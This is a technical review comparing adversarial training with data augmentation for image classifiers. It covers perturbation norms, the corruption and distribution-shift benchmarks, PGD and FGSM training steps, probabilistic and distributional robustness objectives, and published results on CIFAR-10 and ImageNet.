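# Adversarial training and data augmentation compared: robustness to perturbed inputs, to distribution shift and after transfer to new data sets

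## The two methods and the changes in input they must withstand

Adversarial training and data augmentation both train a neural network on altered copies of its training examples so that it keeps giving right answers when its inputs change. Data augmentation alters each copy at random, whereas adversarial training searches, within a size limit, for the alteration that most increases the network's error at that point in training. Most comparisons of the two concern image classifiers, so the changes studied are mostly noise, blur, fog, a new camera or an attacker's edits to the pixels.

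### Training a classifier

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "dog". In a neural network, the label also depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights using pictures with known labels. For each picture they compute a loss, a number that gets smaller as the network gives the correct label a higher probability. Ordinary training changes the weights step by step to lower the average loss over all the training pictures.

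Accuracy is the share of pictures in a separate test set that the network labels correctly. High accuracy on the test set suggests high accuracy on future pictures only if those pictures come from the same distribution, meaning roughly the same sources, selection and labelling. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that nearly all testing in machine learning relies on this assumption.

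Much of the research uses two data sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million training pictures and 50,000 for testing. Networks commonly receive these pictures at 224 by 224 pixels. Training on ImageNet from scratch takes a lot of computation, so many projects instead adapt a pre-trained network, whose weights someone else has already fitted to ImageNet.

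### One photograph under each method

In data augmentation, the training program alters each photograph at random every time it comes up. It may mirror the photograph, crop and enlarge a part, shift the brightness, add noise or blank out a rectangle. *Data Augmentation in Classification and Segmentation* (Alomar, Aysel and Cai, 2023) describes all of these as standard techniques. A photograph labelled "dog" keeps that label, and the program adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered copy. The choice of alteration does not depend on what the network currently gets wrong.

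The developer has to choose transformations that keep the label correct. A mirrored letter or digit may no longer be the same character. Common practice also allows crops as small as 8% of the picture, which may leave out the labelled object. Some methods blend two pictures and blend their labels to match.

Under adversarial training, the program first calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss on this photograph, given the current weights. It then changes the pixels to increase the loss, stops at the set limit, and trains on the result, again with the label "dog". If the limit is small, the photograph looks the same to a person. The weights have changed by the next pass, so the same calculation produces a different pattern. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that augmentation usually relies on transformations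 that developers expect in the test data, while adversarial training uses inputs that are unlikely to occur naturally but expose flaws in the network's decisions.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, define adversarial training as data augmentation in which the perturbation is an attack. This definition is reasonable, but to keep the two methods distinct, this report uses "data augmentation" only for random perturbations.

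### Random, systematic and worst-case changes, and natural shift

A random perturbation is a change sampled separately for each input, independently of the model. Sensor noise in a photograph taken in poor light is the standard example.

A systematic perturbation is a structured change that does the same kind of damage to many inputs, such as fog over a road or blur from an out-of-focus lens. The details can vary from picture to picture.

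A worst-case or adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a particular model fail. The altered input is an adversarial example, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines as a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted perturbation. In a much-cited case, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the pixel values of an ImageNet picture by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and the network GoogLeNet classified it differently.

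Alomar and colleagues call adversarial perturbations "systematic noise", presumably because a rule produces them rather than chance. Readers could confuse this with fog and blur, which don't depend on the network that receives the picture. An attacker computes an adversarial pattern from a network, although the pattern often fools other networks too. In this report, "systematic" therefore refers only to structured changes such as blur, fog or a different camera, and "worst-case" refers to changes aimed at a model.

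Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, reserve the term "natural distribution shift" for test sets of unmodified images. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, built one such test from Google Street View. The training pictures show shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada, and one of the test sets shows shopfronts in France. A change of camera is a natural shift if the test photographs come from a second camera, but a systematic perturbation if a researcher imitates that camera with a filter.

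### How large a change is

Adversarial training needs a limit on the size of the change to an input. This limit is the perturbation radius, usually written ε (epsilon). A norm measures the size by turning the list of changes to individual values into one number. The two norms that matter most are L-infinity and L2. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is ordinary geometric length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

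Suppose a picture has only four values, and an alteration changes them by +0.03, −0.04, 0 and 0. The alteration's L-infinity norm is 0.04, and its L2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.

Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. An L-infinity radius of 8/255 (about 0.031) therefore allows each value to change by up to eight steps, so a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The limit applies to each value separately, so all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) may change at once. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes the same rule as clipping, in which any value that differs from the original by more than the radius ε is moved back to the edge of its allowed range.

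In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) tested their CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 in the L-infinity norm and 128/255 in the L2 norm, both common choices. These limits allow different changes to an image. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.50. Within that L2 limit, an attacker could change one value by half its full range or every value by about 2.3/255. A statement that a network is "robust at ε" means little without the norm and the data set.

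Norms also poorly reflect how people see changes to an image. Brightening a CIFAR-10 picture by a tenth of the full range leaves the object easy to recognise, but the change has an L2 norm of about 5.5, eleven times the usual limit. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) points out that blur, noise and similar damage do not change an image's true label even when their norms are large. It is therefore not obvious that training against tiny worst-case changes should help with corruptions such as fog, as Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) acknowledge in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* before they test it.

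### The test sets

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, the standard tests for noise and structured damage, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They used programs to simulate 15 common corruptions, each at five severities, in the existing test pictures.

| Group | Corruptions | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
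| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, glass panels, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Lighting, stretched image regions, enlargement of small pictures, lossy storage |

Some papers count 19 corruptions, because Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied one extra type per group for use during development. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions. Papers also differ in the severities they use. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports results only at severity 5, while *SwordBench* (2026) omits severity 5 on the grounds that the damage often hides the object. Scores from two papers are comparable only if the severities match.

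The choice of corruptions also affects the average. Laugros and colleagues object that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four of blur but no shifted, rotated or partly hidden objects. A method that handles noise or blur well therefore has that strength counted several times in its average.

Augmentation may also look good because the training alterations resemble the test corruptions without being identical to them. To check this, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) built a second set of corruptions, ImageNet-C-bar, in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They wrote 30 new corruptions, measured how differently each affects a trained network's internal features, and kept the ten least like those of ImageNet-C, including checkerboard patterns, sparkles and concentric waves. They set the severities so that a network trained with only default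 augmentation does about equally badly on both sets (58.1% errors on the old one, 57.7% on the new), so if a method does much worse on the new set, greater overall difficulty is unlikely to be the reason. There is also a CIFAR-10 version.

Four further test sets contain real pictures of ImageNet classes:

- **ImageNet-V2.** Recht and colleagues repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could, with photographs from the same website and period and the same instructions to paid labellers. The result is 10,000 new pictures, on which the models they tested lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy.
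- **ImageNet-A.** Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 classes that ResNet-50, a widely used network, gets wrong. For the dragonfly class they downloaded 81,413 pictures. After the network filter 8,925 remained, a second filter for variety left 1,452, and they picked 80 by hand. They estimate that people label about 90% of the full set correctly.
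- **ImageNet-R.** This set, from *The Many Faces of Robustness*, has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 classes: paintings, embroidery, toys, tattoos and so on.
- **ImageNet-Sketch.** *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes.

Despite its link to the term "adversarial", ImageNet-A is a fixed collection of photographs, the same for every network tested. In an attack-based test, the tester runs an attack against the network being tested and records adversarial accuracy, the share of perturbed pictures it classifies correctly. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) stress in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* that an attack has the advantage of continually exposing new weaknesses, whereas a network may overfit a fixed test set. However, the score holds only for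 the stated attack and radius. A stronger attack may find failures that the first one missed, and Hendrycks and Dietterich note that new attacks often defeat new defences quickly.

### Scores, and a drop that shrinks for the wrong reason

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test pictures. Corruption accuracy is the plain average over all corruption types and severities in a benchmark, so 15 types at five severities give 75 accuracies to average. Hendrycks and Dietterich report a variant, the mean corruption error. For each corruption, they divide the network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network, then average the 15 ratios. ResNet-50 scores 76.7%, so its errors on corrupted pictures average about three quarters of AlexNet's.

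Many studies care less about the level than about the loss. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, use the relative drop:

relative accuracy drop = 1 − (corruption accuracy ÷ clean accuracy)

A network with 90% accuracy on clean inputs and 72% on corrupted inputs has a relative drop of 20%. Laugros and colleagues report the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy, here 0.8, as a robustness score.

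Either number can improve while the network gets worse. Yamada and Otani adapted a network to object detection, once with and once without augmentation during the adaptation. With augmentation, the relative drop shrank from 22.29% to 21.21%, but the detection score also fell, from 36.42% to 31.47% on clean pictures and from 28.30% to 24.80% on corrupted ones. The augmented detector looked more robust only because its score fell by a larger proportion on clean pictures than on corrupted ones.

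The same thing happens with a simple difference in accuracy. On ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues found that adversarial training narrowed the gap between ordinary photographs and renditions from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but accuracy fell on both, from 92.1% to 74.9% on photographs and from 36.1% to 31.4% on renditions. A relative drop is informative only alongside the two accuracies used to calculate it.

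Raw accuracy on changed inputs can also mislead, because a network may score higher on them only because it had higher clean accuracy to begin with. Taori and colleagues give the example of one network that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second starts ten points ahead but ends only one point ahead. They therefore plot many ordinary models, fit a curve that predicts shifted accuracy from clean accuracy, and define a network's effective robustness as its shifted accuracy above that curve. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2, a network with 76% on the original test should reach about 64.2% on the new one, so a network that reached 66% would have an effective robustness of 1.8 points. Taori and colleagues also require positive relative robustness, the gain in shifted accuracy over the same network without the method. The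 adversarially trained network fails that requirement on ImageNet-R, where its relative robustness is −4.7 points.

### Adapting a pre-trained network

Developers often adapt a robust ImageNet network to new data, commonly in one of two ways, both described in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020). In fixed-feature transfer, the developer keeps the pre-trained weights fixed and trains only a new output layer, which takes the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer as its input. For object detection, the new part is a larger task head. In full fine-tuning, called full-network transfer in that paper, training starts from the pre-trained weights and updates all of them on the new data. This takes more computation and usually gives higher accuracy.

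Suppose a developer trains a network adversarially on ImageNet and adapts it to CIFAR-10. The developer can check whether accuracy carries over by comparing the network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of a network whose pre-training was ordinary. Checking whether robustness carries over requires a test on CIFAR-10-C or under attack. Salman and colleagues studied accuracy, while Yamada and Otani studied robustness to corruptions, and a good result on one does not imply a good result on the other. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) notes that transfer saves data and training time but does not by itself address robustness, and that adversarial training on the new data requires the data and time that transfer was meant to save.

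The method of transfer matters especially for robustness. Yamada and Otani warn that full fine-tuning can erase the robust features learned in pre-training. Freezing the pre-trained weights preserves these features, though the new output layer may still use them badly.

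## Training on the average perturbation and on the worst one

Data augmentation and adversarial training each minimise an average over the training pictures, but they average different quantities. Let x be a picture, y its label, θ the network's weights and ℓ(x, y; θ) the loss. For one picture, the two quantities are:

data augmentation: Eₜ[ℓ(t(x), y; θ)]

adversarial training: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ)

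Here t is a random transformation, such as a crop or added noise, and Eₜ is the average over its possible draws. The vector δ lists the changes to the pixel values, and ε is the perturbation radius. The set of all changes no larger than ε is usually called a ball, whatever its shape.

The worst-case objective comes from robust optimisation, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it the standard description of adversarial training in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Its main attraction, they point out, is that no allowed change can fool the network on a picture if the maximum loss for that picture is small enough. A maximum is never below an average, so a low worst-case loss implies a low average loss for any random noise that stays inside the ball. The reverse does not hold, because a few changes can have very high loss even when the average is low.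 Neither objective restricts the loss for changes outside its own ball or distribution, such as fog when the training changes were all faint noise.

### One training step of each

Data augmentation differs from ordinary training only in that, at each step, the program applies a randomly drawn transformation to each picture before computing the loss.

Adversarial training replaces the random draw with a search, most often by projected gradient descent (PGD). For an L-infinity limit, the program does the following with each picture:

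1. Choose a random starting change δ inside the ball.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values of x + δ. Each entry of g gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises.
3. Add α · sign(g) to δ, which moves every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project δ back into the ball by clipping each entry to between −ε and ε, and keep x + δ within the valid range of pixel values.
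5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Update the weights on the loss at x + δ, with δ held fixed.

For example, a pixel might have the value 100, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. If the random start is 103 and the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 105, then 107, then 108, where clipping stops it. For an L2 limit, the program steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and shortens δ whenever it is longer than ε.

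The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step version. It starts from the unaltered picture and takes a single step of size ε:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(x, y; θ))

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the fast gradient sign method by treating the loss as linear in the pixels. In a linear model with weights w, a change δ shifts the output by w · δ, and the largest shift within the L-infinity limit ε comes from δ = ε · sign(w). With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, this shift is εmn, or about 96m for a CIFAR-10 picture at ε = 8/255. If each value instead moves by ε in a random direction, and all the weights have magnitude m, the contributions mostly cancel. The typical shift is then about 1.7m, and it lowers the loss as often as it raises it.

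Goodfellow and colleagues checked this on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. The error rate was 86.2% after training with random changes of ±ε to each pixel, 90.4% after training with uniform noise within the same limits, and 17.9% after adversarial training.

FGSM finds the exact worst case for a linear model with two classes, but only an approximation for a deep network. Kireev and colleagues note that training on FGSM examples sometimes produces a network that withstands FGSM but fails against PGD, although at small radii the one-step FGSM works as well as the longer PGD search. PGD may also miss the worst point. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around individual pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, even though the end points lay far apart. PGD is therefore a reasonable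 stand-in for the worst case, but these runs can't rule out a rare, much worse point. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi prove in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, the common units that output zero for negative inputs, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in general.

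Line 6 updates the weights as if δ were fixed, although changing the weights also changes which δ is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this when δ truly maximizes the loss and the loss is smooth. At a maximum, a small shift in δ has no first-order effect on the loss, so the gradient with respect to the weights is the same whether or not δ moves with them. PGD on a ReLU network meets neither condition exactly, so in practice the step is an approximation.

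### Gaussian noise and the sphere it lands on

Developers who train with Gaussian noise add an independent random number, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to each of a picture's d values. The squared length of the noise is a sum of d squares that average σ² each, so the length is close to σ√d. A CIFAR-10 picture has d = 3,072, so σ = 0.1 gives a length of about 5.54. The fluctuations largely cancel across so many terms, and well over 99% of draws have a length between 5.3 and 5.8.

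The noisy copies therefore lie near the surface of a sphere around the original picture, with almost none well inside it. Kireev and colleagues conclude that noise augmentation in effect minimises the average loss over this sphere, which guarantees nothing about the loss inside. A network may even overfit to the one noise level used in training. Adversarial training with an L2 limit covers the whole ball, to the extent that the search for the worst perturbation succeeds.

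A low average error on noisy training pictures also may not carry over to new ones. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise at σ = 0.15. It reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training pictures but only 77.5% on noisy test pictures.

### A flat decision boundary

A simple geometric example shows why a network can withstand almost all random changes of length 5.5 and still fail against an adversarial change of length 0.5.

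Suppose a flat boundary separates the pictures that the network labels correctly from those it gets wrong, and that the original picture lies at distance r from it on the correct side. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the picture across. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are, and the rest of the noise moves the picture parallel to the boundary. The error rate μ under noise is therefore

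μ = Φ(−r/σ), or equivalently r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below z.

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the original input. The noisy copies are more than 20 times further away than that, yet the network classifies 99% of them correctly. Moving the boundary out to 0.3 cuts the error rate under noise to about 0.13%, so a small gain in worst-case distance goes with a large relative fall in noise errors. The move would also stop an attacker with an L2 limit of 0.25, who would have succeeded when the boundary was at 0.23.

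The same formula explains why random noise is a slow way to obtain worst-case robustness. When the boundary is 0.5 away from an input, roughly the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10, only about 3 noisy copies in 10 million cross it. Well before the boundary is that far away, noise augmentation at this σ produces almost no mistakes to correct, whereas an attack can move the input directly towards the boundary.

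### From noise errors to adversarial examples

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the error nearest the clean picture. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicts for a flat boundary. They conclude that adversarial examples lie about where the networks' error rates under noise would suggest, and that no strange property of the boundary is needed to explain them.

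Noise augmentation and adversarial training both increased the noise level a network could withstand and the distance to the nearest error. Noise augmentation had the larger effect on the first, and adversarial training on the second. Ford and colleagues also tested several published defences that had appeared to resist attack only because they disrupted the gradients that attackers use. None of these improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so a noise test is an easy way to check a claimed defence.

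For pictures that are already noisy, the link rests on a theorem. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a share μ of noisy copies (below one half) are errors, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), whatever the shape of the error region. A flat boundary reaches this maximum, so it is the most favourable shape for a given error rate. The theorem does not cover the distance from the clean picture. There the flat boundary is an empirical approximation, and it fails in several ways:

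- **Errors that noise rarely finds.** Noise at σ = 0.08 turned 0.1% of copies of one ImageNet panda picture into "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, it found an error at only 0.024.
- **Adversarially trained networks.** The CIFAR-10 network of this kind departed furthest from the formula, with errors further away than its noise results predicted.
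- **Defences fitted to one norm.** An adversarially trained MNIST network withstood small L-infinity changes but scored 78.2% under Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white.
- **Changes unlike noise.** At the most severe contrast corruption in CIFAR-10-C, the adversarially trained network scored 55.3% and the ordinary one 85.7%.

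The theorem and the measurements give good reason to think that robustness to Gaussian noise and robustness to small L2 attacks usually rise together, but no comparable reason to expect a gain in robustness to fog or contrast changes.

### Between the average and the worst case

A simple compromise is to draw k random changes for each picture and train on the one with the highest loss. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly describe adversarial training as a search for hard examples among the noisy inputs. Random draws need no gradient with respect to the picture, so the method also suits crops and rotations. It exposes common failures but misses rare ones. With k = 100, a picture that fails on 5% of draws almost always produces at least one failure, but one that fails on 0.1% of draws produces none about 90% of the time. At the flat boundary 0.5 away, a developer would need about 3.5 million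 draws to expect a single failure. Training on the worst of k draws therefore controls the more common failures, provided that future changes come from the same distribution as the draws.

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, put the two objectives on a continuous scale:

(E over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ)^q)^(1/q)

At q = 1 the measure is the average loss, and as q grows it approaches the maximum. Suppose 99 of 100 equally likely changes give a loss of 0.1 and one gives a loss of 10. The measure is about 0.2 at q = 1, 6.3 at q = 10 and 9.5 at q = 100. By Markov's inequality, the share of changes with loss above c is at most (measure/c)^q. This bound holds for each picture under the chosen distribution of changes, whatever the shape of the network's decision boundary.

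For large q, simple random sampling underestimates the measure because rare, very high losses dominate it. Rice and colleagues therefore used a sampler that gradually concentrates on changes with high loss. They obtained these losses on CIFAR-10 for L-infinity changes of up to 0.03:

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
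| Random perturbations | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

Random training gives the lowest loss at q = 1 and q = 10, and adversarial training does from q = 100 on. Simple sampling would have estimated the randomly trained network's loss at q = 1,000 as 0.756 instead of 3.140, making that network look slightly better than the adversarially trained one. Rice and colleagues also trained MNIST networks directly on intermediate values of q, with some success, but found the sampling too demanding for good results on CIFAR-10.

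### Tolerating a small share of failures

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, replace the exponent q with a tolerance ρ, which is easier to interpret. They count the network as wrong on a picture only if more than a share ρ of random changes make it fail. With ρ = 0.01, it must label the picture correctly under at least 99% of these changes. The matching loss is the level that at most a share ρ of changes exceed. That level is hard to minimise directly, so they minimise an upper bound, the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst share ρ of changes.

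In each training step, the program draws M random changes for each picture, estimates the loss that the worst share ρ of them exceeds, and updates the weights using those draws. With 20 draws and ρ = 0.1, it would train on roughly the worst two. With ρ = 1/M, it would train on about the single worst, as in the worst-of-k method.

Robey and colleagues prove that this relaxation can remove the conflict with clean accuracy in the simple setting of a linear classifier and two classes of Gaussian data. As the dimension d of the data grows, the gap between the lowest achievable probabilistic error and the lowest clean error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any fixed ρ above zero, but does not vanish at ρ = 0.

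Classifying 99% of random perturbations correctly is easier than withstanding the worst one. In 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary only about 0.02 from the picture leaves 99% of an L2 ball of radius 0.5 on the correct side. A classifier can therefore meet the 99% requirement even if an attacker can change its output by moving the picture a twenty-fifth of the permitted distance. The objective limits failures under the specified random distribution but does not protect against an attacker who chooses the perturbation.

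On CIFAR-10, with perturbations in an L-infinity radius of 8/255, Robey and colleagues' network had 93.82% accuracy on unperturbed test images. For 88.55% of test images, it gave the right label on at least 99% of random perturbations, but its accuracy under a PGD attack was 0.71%. A network trained with PGD had lower accuracy on unperturbed images (84.38%) and met the 99% threshold for fewer images (82.32%), but its accuracy under the PGD attack was 47.07%.

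Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, reached a different verdict after comparing 229 networks. They report that adversarial training usually beats methods designed for random perturbations, even on random perturbations. They also object that Robey and colleagues' code includes pictures that the network misclassifies before any change, and they leave these out of their own scores. That choice matters a great deal, because adversarial training misclassifies more clean pictures. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 network at a radius of 0.03. In the fourth column, the score is multiplied by clean accuracy to approximate the share of all test pictures:

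| Training | Clean accuracy | At least 99% of draws correct, among pictures first classified correctly | The same, among all pictures | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% | 0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 94.90% | 89.4% | 0% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83.2% | 0% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% | 46.34% |

AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks. Among all pictures, plain noise training ranks first and PGD training last. The PGD figure of 82.2% almost matches Robey and colleagues' 82.32%, so the two papers' results for that method agree once the denominator is the same. Their results for CVaR training differ, mainly because Zhang and colleagues' version lost more clean accuracy.

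*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) gives some support to CVaR training, which had the highest lower bound on the paper's own measure of probabilistic robustness, over 90.6% on CIFAR-10.

Adversarial training does better against larger random changes. When uniform noise reaches a radius of 0.1, about three times the training radius, the same multiplication gives an average accuracy of about 81% for PGD training and 78% for uniform-noise training. At 0.12, however, a network trained with Gaussian noise roughly ties with the PGD network. These results favour noise augmentation when the random noise is small and there is no attacker. The claim that adversarial training brings robustness to random noise "for free" holds only for pictures that the network classifies correctly without noise.

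### Robustness to a shifted distribution

The objectives so far limit the change to each picture separately. Distributional robustness instead limits how far the data as a whole may move. The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change to the examples that turns one distribution into another. If change is measured as squared L2 distance, an average limit of 0.04 over four pictures allows an L2 change of 0.2 to each, or 0.4 to one and none to the rest.

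Sinha and colleagues minimise the worst average loss over all distributions within a distance ρ of the data (here ρ is a distance and not Robey and colleagues' tolerance). Nobody can search all those distributions directly, so they use an equivalent form, in which each picture x₀ gets a penalised loss:

φ(x₀) = max over x of [ℓ(x, y; θ) − γ · cost(x, x₀)]

Training alters the original picture step by step to increase this penalised loss, then updates the weights using the altered picture. A larger penalty γ keeps the altered picture closer to the original. For any γ, the average loss under every distribution within distance ρ of the training data is at most γρ plus the average of φ. Extending the bound to the population from which the training data were drawn adds a term for sampling error.

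Computing φ reliably requires a loss that is smooth in the pixels, meaning that its gradient changes at a rate of at most L. If γ exceeds L, the penalised loss has a single peak and gradient steps find it efficiently. ReLU networks are not smooth in this sense, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smoother units. The large γ also makes the guarantee useful only for small shifts. Brightening every CIFAR-10 picture by a tenth of the full range moves each one about 31 in squared L2 distance, so a bound covering that shift would contain the term 31γ and would probably be too loose to use. If the distance between examples with different labels is set to infinity, as is usual for classifiers, the guarantee also excludes any shift in how often each class occurs.

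In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) use a weaker assumption, that the loss itself changes at a limited rate. They measure the change to each picture in the L-infinity norm and cap the root mean square of these changes across pictures. Ordinary adversarial training is the limiting case in which the cap applies to the largest change instead.

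They show that, for small budgets, the best attack applies FGSM to each picture with a step proportional to the size of that picture's gradient. If two pictures have gradients of sizes 1 and 3 and share a budget of 8/255, the attack changes the first by about 3.6/255 and the second by about 10.7/255. It does not change pictures that the network already gets wrong. The theory is a first-order approximation for small budgets, so it does not certify a network at a fixed budget such as 8/255.

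Bai and colleagues fine-tuned five robust CIFAR-10 networks against such attacks for up to 20 passes through the data. This improved robustness to the distributional attack and left robustness to ordinary attacks about the same. The gains were smaller for networks pre-trained with 20 to 100 million synthetic images. These tests used an attacker with a shared pixel budget, so they don't establish that the method helps with images from a new camera or country.

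### Diversity as well as difficulty

A shift to a new domain, such as from photographs to sketches, moves pictures much further than any of these budgets allow. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models*, argue that the diversity of the augmented pictures matters in this case, along with their closeness to the test domain. Their bound has three parts:

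error on the test domain ≤ error on the training data + distance between the two distributions + a term for sample size and model complexity

It assumes that the transformations preserve the correct labels, that the distributions have sufficiently smooth densities and that the training examples are independent draws.

Zhou and colleagues also show that adversarial training with radius ε amounts to ordinary training on a distribution no further than ε from the original. If the sketches are at distance 10 from the original distribution and ε is 0.5, even the most difficult adversarial pictures are still at least 9.5 away from the sketches. Varied augmentations can produce pictures further from the original distribution, and a wider variety is more likely to include something close to the new domain.

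The argument explains why difficulty alone may not be enough, but it does not prove that diversity improves accuracy. An upper bound can fall while the actual error stays the same, and making pictures more varied can also move them away from the test domain. A developer also cannot measure the distance to a domain that has not yet appeared. Zhou and colleagues' method trains on adversarial examples from a second network that had learned from far more varied pictures, so its results do not separate the effect of diversity from that of difficulty.

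## Adversarial training against noise augmentation on corrupted images

Early tests gave conflicting results on whether adversarial training helps with common corruptions. Ford and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 76.3% to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% they reached by training with Gaussian noise. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that it lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C, from 39.2% to 29.1% for a ResNet-50 and from 45.0% to 35.0% for the larger ResNet-152. The ResNet-152's accuracy on fog fell from 49.1% to 4.6%.

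Both groups tested networks that other researchers had trained to withstand adversarial attacks. Kireev and colleagues noticed that nobody had adjusted the perturbation radius for corrupted images. A radius suited to defending against attacks may be far too large for corruptions such as snow and blur.

### Tuning the perturbation radius

Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small network, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class. On CIFAR-10 they tried seven L-infinity radii from 0.1/255 to 16/255, eight L2 radii from 0.01 to 1, and five noise levels from 0.02 to 0.2. For each method they kept the setting with the highest accuracy on corrupted images. The only other augmentations were mirroring and cropping, which do not resemble the test corruptions.

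| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| Gaussian noise on every picture | 92.5% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 46.7% |
| Gaussian noise on half the pictures | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |

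The L-infinity score of 82.7% on CIFAR-10-C comes from training with a radius of 1/255. At 8/255, the usual choice in research on attacks, accuracy was 73.8%, slightly worse than with ordinary training. Accuracy with L2 training also peaked at a small radius, reaching 83.4% at 0.1, then fell to 79.4% at the customary 0.5 and 73.7% at 1. Kireev and colleagues attribute the decline to lower accuracy on clean images. A larger radius makes the network misclassify more of them, and beyond some point these errors outweigh the gain in robustness.

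Choosing settings on the test corruptions could make a method look more robust than it is. Kireev and colleagues therefore chose the radius for their adversarial methods again, using the four spare corruption types instead. They got the same radius in five of six cases, and in the sixth the test accuracy did not change.

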